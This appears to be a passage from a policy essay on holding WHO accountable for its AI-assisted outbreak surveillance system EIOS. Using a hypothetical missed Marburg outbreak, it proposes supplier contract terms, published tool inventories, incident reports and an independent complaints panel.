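| WHO's Executive Board and Health Assembly | They can instruct the Director-General | Member states | Most documents and debates |

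In the Marburg case nobody broke a rule, so WHO's investigators would have no misconduct to investigate. WHO's auditors could ask why the department accepted an untested update, but the widow cannot require them to, and they do not award compensation. Her government could raise the matter at the Health Assembly, but it may prefer not to if its own surveillance also missed the deaths.

The Joint Inspection Unit is the UN system's only external oversight body that covers all its participating organisations. Its *Report of the Joint Inspection Unit for 2025* (January 2026) lists 13 reviews planned for 2026, none of them devoted to AI. The closest are one on digital transformation, whose description mentions AI, and one on data governance left over from 2025. The unit can add topics during the year. In 2025 it added a review of the World Meteorological Organization's governance at the request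 of that body's Executive Council, which contributed $65,000. WHO's Executive Board could request a review of AI in the same way.

Such a review could have some effect. WHO accepted 85.2% of the unit's recommendations from 2017 to 2024 and reports that it has implemented 92.3% of those, or about 79% of the total. The average across all 28 organisations is 64%. These figures rely on self-reporting, and the unit planned to check a sample of older recommendations in 2026. But with 11 inspectors, the unit would be much better at finding out whether UN bodies generally test software updates than at investigating one missed broadcast. Its statute also leaves individual misconduct to others. The unit has received only 18 allegations since 2015, and it either refers such cases to the organisation's investigators or advises the complainant to contact them.

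### Independence and the missing forum

There are good reasons for keeping WHO out of national courts. Suppose the alert had worked, and the country had lost $50 million in tourism. If its courts could hear a claim against WHO, the government might sue over the alert, or seize the EIOS logs to find out which nurse had spoken to the radio station. WHO has to be able to protect its sources and publish news that governments dislike. Lawsuits could also teach WHO's staff to keep quiet when in doubt. A government or an airline that lost money from a false alert would be easy to identify and could afford lawyers, while the victims of a missed outbreak would often be poor and unable to prove what caused their illness.

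The case against immunity is that it protects WHO even when WHO has been careless. The widow did not choose EIOS, cannot vote at the Health Assembly and may not know that software was involved. If only governments can demand an answer, WHO may never have to explain a mistake that embarrasses no government. This could also weaken surveillance, because people who distrust a system may stop reporting to it. Mitra, Sumona and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* that weak accountability and a lack of public trust can hold back AI surveillance in poorer countries. Their paper is conceptual, though, and does not measure how much trust changes when people have somewhere to complain.

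The argument from independence is a convincing reason to keep WHO out of national courts, but it doesn't justify exempting WHO from independent review that no single government controls. WHO already accepts such review in disputes with its employees, where the ILO's tribunal can rule against it. An employee whom WHO wrongly dismisses after the Marburg outbreak therefore has a better chance of a hearing than the family of someone who died in it.

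### What WHO needs from the company that runs EIOS

WHO can hold a supplier responsible only for what the contract covers. The Joint Research Centre wants to concentrate on research, so WHO has chosen a company, Adappt.ai, to "gradually assume" the maintenance, operation and further development of EIOS. The handover moves work from a public institution subject to EU law to a company whose main obligations to WHO are those the two have agreed. WHO's description of the partnership does not include the terms of the contract.

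The company is working on anomaly detection, semantic search, web page collection and a new category editor, while other organisations are building the recommender, the noise filter and the radio transcription. In the Marburg case, the company might reply that its update was sound and that the transcription tool had started to spell the disease differently. Both builders could show that their own part worked. WHO would need records from both to find the fault, and the authority to make them fix it together.

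Four contract terms would matter most:

- Logs: the supplier records what each tool did to each report, and which version did it. At five kilobytes a report, 300,000 reports a day would take up about 550 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. WHO should own the logs and decide in advance when it will release them, because its immunity could otherwise keep them from everyone else.
- Notice of updates: WHO gets a new version early enough to test it, and can refuse it or return to the old one. Ten old outbreak reports in each language would have been enough to reveal the Marburg fault, since none in the affected language would have received a disease tag. Urgent security fixes can't wait for a full test, so WHO would have to run the tests straight afterwards.
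- Audit: WHO and an independent tester can examine the system at the supplier's premises. If the supplier builds on another company's language model, these rights must extend to that company as well, or the audit will stop where the supplier's own code does.
- Exit: WHO can move EIOS to someone else, with the code, keyword rules, data and instructions, and the old supplier keeps it running in the meantime.

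Exit is the easiest to neglect, because nobody needs it while the relationship is good. WHO is in a strong position for now, since people at the Joint Research Centre still know how EIOS works. In five years they may have moved on, and the company's engineers could be the only ones who can repair it. Once a year, WHO could ask a second team to rebuild a working copy from the files. If the team failed, WHO would know that it could not use its right to leave.

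Compensation is a weaker protection than control over the AI tool. Suppose the company's liability is limited to one year's fees of $2 million, and a delayed response costs the affected countries $200 million. The full payment would cover only 1% of the loss, and it would go to WHO, not to those countries. A higher limit might drive away small suppliers, so WHO would do better to negotiate for testing and access.

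WHO also has to pass these protections on to the member states that use EIOS. If only WHO receives notice of an update, a ministry that relies on the feed will not know to check its local radio stations more carefully that week.

### Owners, inventories, incident reports and complaints

Every chain of AI tools should have a named owner who can stop an update. PAHO's AI-GUARD checklist requires a senior owner for each larger project, but the Marburg fault could lie between two projects that each have an owner. The owner of the whole chain should also keep a record of her requests. If she requested money for language tests and the department refused, the record would show that the department made that decision.

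Outsiders can ask about a tool only if they know it exists. Digital Watch's *AI in practice across the UN system* reports that the UN's AI Resource Hub involves more than 50 UN entities and that eight projects were chosen for a public event. Such events help organisations share ideas, but organisations are unlikely to present their failures there. A published inventory would list every tool that affects health decisions, with its builder, version, owner, and the languages in which that version has been tested. If the EIOS entry had shown that nobody had tested the local language since the update, the ministry could have assigned someone to listen to the radio.

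The World Intellectual Property Organization publishes automatic transcripts of most of its public meetings, with a timestamp for every word, so a delegate who suspects a mistake can find the moment in the recording. WHO could not publish all its outbreak reports this way without exposing sources, and a list of the languages that EIOS handles badly might help someone hide an outbreak. WHO could share such details with member states and publish the rest.

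Incident reports would show how the tools fail in use. WHO should publish one whenever a fault delays the detection of a confirmed outbreak by more than a day, or stops a tool from working in one language for more than a day. If it waited for proof of harm, it would publish almost none, because harm is so hard to prove. Each report would give the cause, the duration, the countries affected and what WHO had changed. Member states would have to avoid treating a rising number of reports as a sign of decline, since a department that starts to look for faults will find more of them, and it will soon stop looking if they cut its budget in response.

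People outside WHO also need somewhere to take a complaint. The World Bank, which the 1947 Convention also covers, has had an Inspection Panel since 1993. People who believe a Bank project has harmed them can ask the panel to investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel reports to the Bank's board and cannot award damages, and the Bank has kept its immunity. WHO could set up a similar panel for AI, perhaps jointly with PAHO and other UN agencies so the same few experts could serve them all. At $2 million a year, the panel would cost about 0.1% of WHO's base budget even if WHO paid for it alone.

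Such a panel would need the right to read WHO's logs and supplier contracts, and to publish its findings without the Director-General's approval. It would also need clear policies to apply, since it could hardly fault the department for accepting an untested update if no rule required a test. It would not have to decide whether the delay caused one particular death. It could find that WHO should have tested the update and tell the widow so. It could also recommend that WHO pay something to all the affected families, and WHO would have to say publicly if it refused.
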